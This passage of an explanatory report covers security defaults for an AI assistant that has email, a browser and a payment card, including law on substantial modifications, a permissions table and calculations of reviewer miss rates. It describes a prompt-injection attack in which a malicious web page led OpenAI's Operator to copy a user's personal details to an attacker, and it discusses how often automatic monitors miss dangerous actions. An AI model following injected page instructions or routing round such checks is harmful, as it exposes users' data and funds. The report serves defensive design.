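Agents already on sale in December 2027 come under the main requirements only after a substantial modification. Addleshaw Goddard notes that even a security update can count as one if it creates risks the manufacturer hadn't foreseen, for example by materially changing where data flows. Giving an existing assistant access to a payment card might well count too. But according to Orrick, a substantial modification doesn't oblige the manufacturer to make the whole of an older product comply.

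The Act doesn't define a secure default for an agent, so a vendor could argue that asking the user is secure because the user decides, or that automatic review is secure because it catches more. But Orrick explains that manufacturers must judge the risk against the law's standard, not their own commercial strategy or costs. Under such a rule, Microsoft would have found it hard to defend leaving its 2016 macro block switched off.

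The rule about unauthorised changes is less clear for agents than it would have been for Word. Melissa's victims clearly had not authorised it to lower their security settings. But an agent acts on its user's instructions, so after it changes a setting, the vendor and the user may disagree about whether the instructions covered the change.

### An assistant with mail, a browser and a payment card

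Suppose the bookkeeper's AI assistant can use her mailbox, a web browser and the firm's payment card. Her firm has no IT department, and she will probably never open the settings.

The assistant has all three parts of the lethal trifecta: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. For an email agent, the Frontier Model Forum suggests accepting mail only from trusted senders, limiting access to the inbox, or sending only to approved recipients. The assistant's user often gets invoices from new suppliers, so the first restriction would stop her work. She seldom writes to new people, so the third would disrupt it least.

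| Action | Default | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reading email and web pages | Run silently | This is most of the job, and she would soon approve such prompts without reading them |
| Drafting | Run silently | She can delete a bad draft, and nothing has left the firm |
| Sending to a new recipient | Ask, after automatic review | It is infrequent, and she can judge it |
| Paying | Block with a way round | Money is hard to get back, so she confirms each payment in the card company's app |
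| Installing an add-on | Block with a way round | An add-on brings in a stranger's instructions permanently, so she has to install it herself |
| Changing its own permissions | Block outright | Nothing the assistant reads should be able to loosen its limits |

An assistant should be able to read without asking permission only if reading doesn't also send data. It must not load remote images or open web addresses found in an email, because either could send the user's data to a stranger. Some vendors offer a "logged out" mode, in which the agent browses without the user's accounts. This would be a sensible default for looking things up.

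The prompt for a new recipient should show the address, the attachments and where the address came from. If the user already writes to the recipient, the email goes through automatic review without a prompt. But a criminal may have taken over a supplier's account, so sending customer files to anyone outside the firm should also trigger the prompt, even if the address is familiar.

For payments, an approval button in the assistant's window would be too weak a safeguard. It takes one click, and the user would be relying on the assistant's description of what she was paying for. Approving the payment in the card company's app lets her see the payee and amount independently. This makes the card less convenient, and she may fairly ask why the assistant has one. A reasonable exception is for payments within a limit she sets in the same app, such as $50 a month for one named supplier.

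Add-ons should come from a directory of tools that the vendor has vetted. The Frontier Model Forum suggests testing any other add-on in a sandbox before giving it real data. Under the last row of the table, she can still change the assistant's permissions on a screen that the assistant cannot operate.

The browser could undermine all of this, because the assistant could use web pages to send email, buy things, install extensions or change account settings without using the tools that the rules cover. Christodorescu and colleagues describe an attack on OpenAI's browser agent, Operator. A malicious page sent Operator to a site where the user was signed in, and Operator copied personal details from that site into a text box on the attacker's page, where the attacker received them at once.

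Rules about clicks and keystrokes can't prevent this, because a click alone doesn't reveal what it will do. Christodorescu and colleagues point to ceLLMate, a research system that instead checks the requests a browser sends to websites. Purchases and posted messages are easier to recognise in those requests. Until ordinary products have similar checks, the assistant's browser should stay signed out of her email, her bank and any shop that stores the card.

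Under these defaults, if the assistant takes 200 actions a day, including five emails to new recipients and two payments, she has to confirm only seven. Judging by the Android experiment, seven confirmations a day are still enough for her attention to fade, which is why the payments require more than a single click.

### How many of 1,000 dangerous requests get through

Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers gives rates for asking and for automatic review. Outright blocks need an assumption, because no study has measured how many of the reviewer's misses they would catch. The number of dangerous requests that get past both is

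1,000 × m × (1 − c),

where m is the share that the reviewer misses and c is the share of those misses that the outright blocks stop. In Anthropic's study, m was 11%.

| Default | Dangerous requests that get through |
|---|---|
| Asking | 864 |
| Asking, after 50 or more earlier prompts | About 950 |
| Automatic review | 110 |
| Automatic review, with a person also checking everything it allows | 104 |
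| Review plus outright blocks, if c is 10% | 99 |
| Review plus outright blocks, if c is 50% | 55 |

Blocks that stop one in ten of the reviewer's misses would do slightly more good than a person who checks every action. But the blocks could stop fewer than that, because simple rules stop requests that are easy to describe, and a reviewer probably catches most of those already. The blocks also have to be ordinary code. Anthropic's list of actions never to approve is part of the reviewing model, so the 11% may already reflect it.

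More requests would get past the reviewer if the miss rate were higher. At 17%, the earlier Anthropic figure that Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* stresses, 170 would get past, and 85 would remain if c were 50%. At 81%, the figure from Ji and colleagues, those numbers would be 810 and 405.

The protection a block gives also depends on what happens after it. Claude Code can prompt the user after repeated blocks. If every blocked request led to a prompt and people answered as the testers did, they would approve 800 of the 937 commands that auto mode had blocked. With the 116 it missed, 916 of 1,053 commands would run, or 870 in 1,000, which is no better than asking from the start. In practice, the agent usually finds a safer method, and a user might hesitate after seeing several refusals. For the most dangerous actions, though, the agent should stop rather than ask.

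Outright blocks also refuse harmless requests. If 5% of the bookkeeper's ordinary tasks fell under such a rule, the assistant would refuse 50 in every 1,000, whereas the first version of auto mode wrongly blocked about four in 1,000 harmless actions. A vendor should therefore use only a few outright blocks, where the losses are largest. Suppose 10 of the 110 requests that get past the reviewer are payments of $5,000, and each of the others costs $20 to put right. Blocking those payments would stop 9% of the requests and prevent 96% of the loss.
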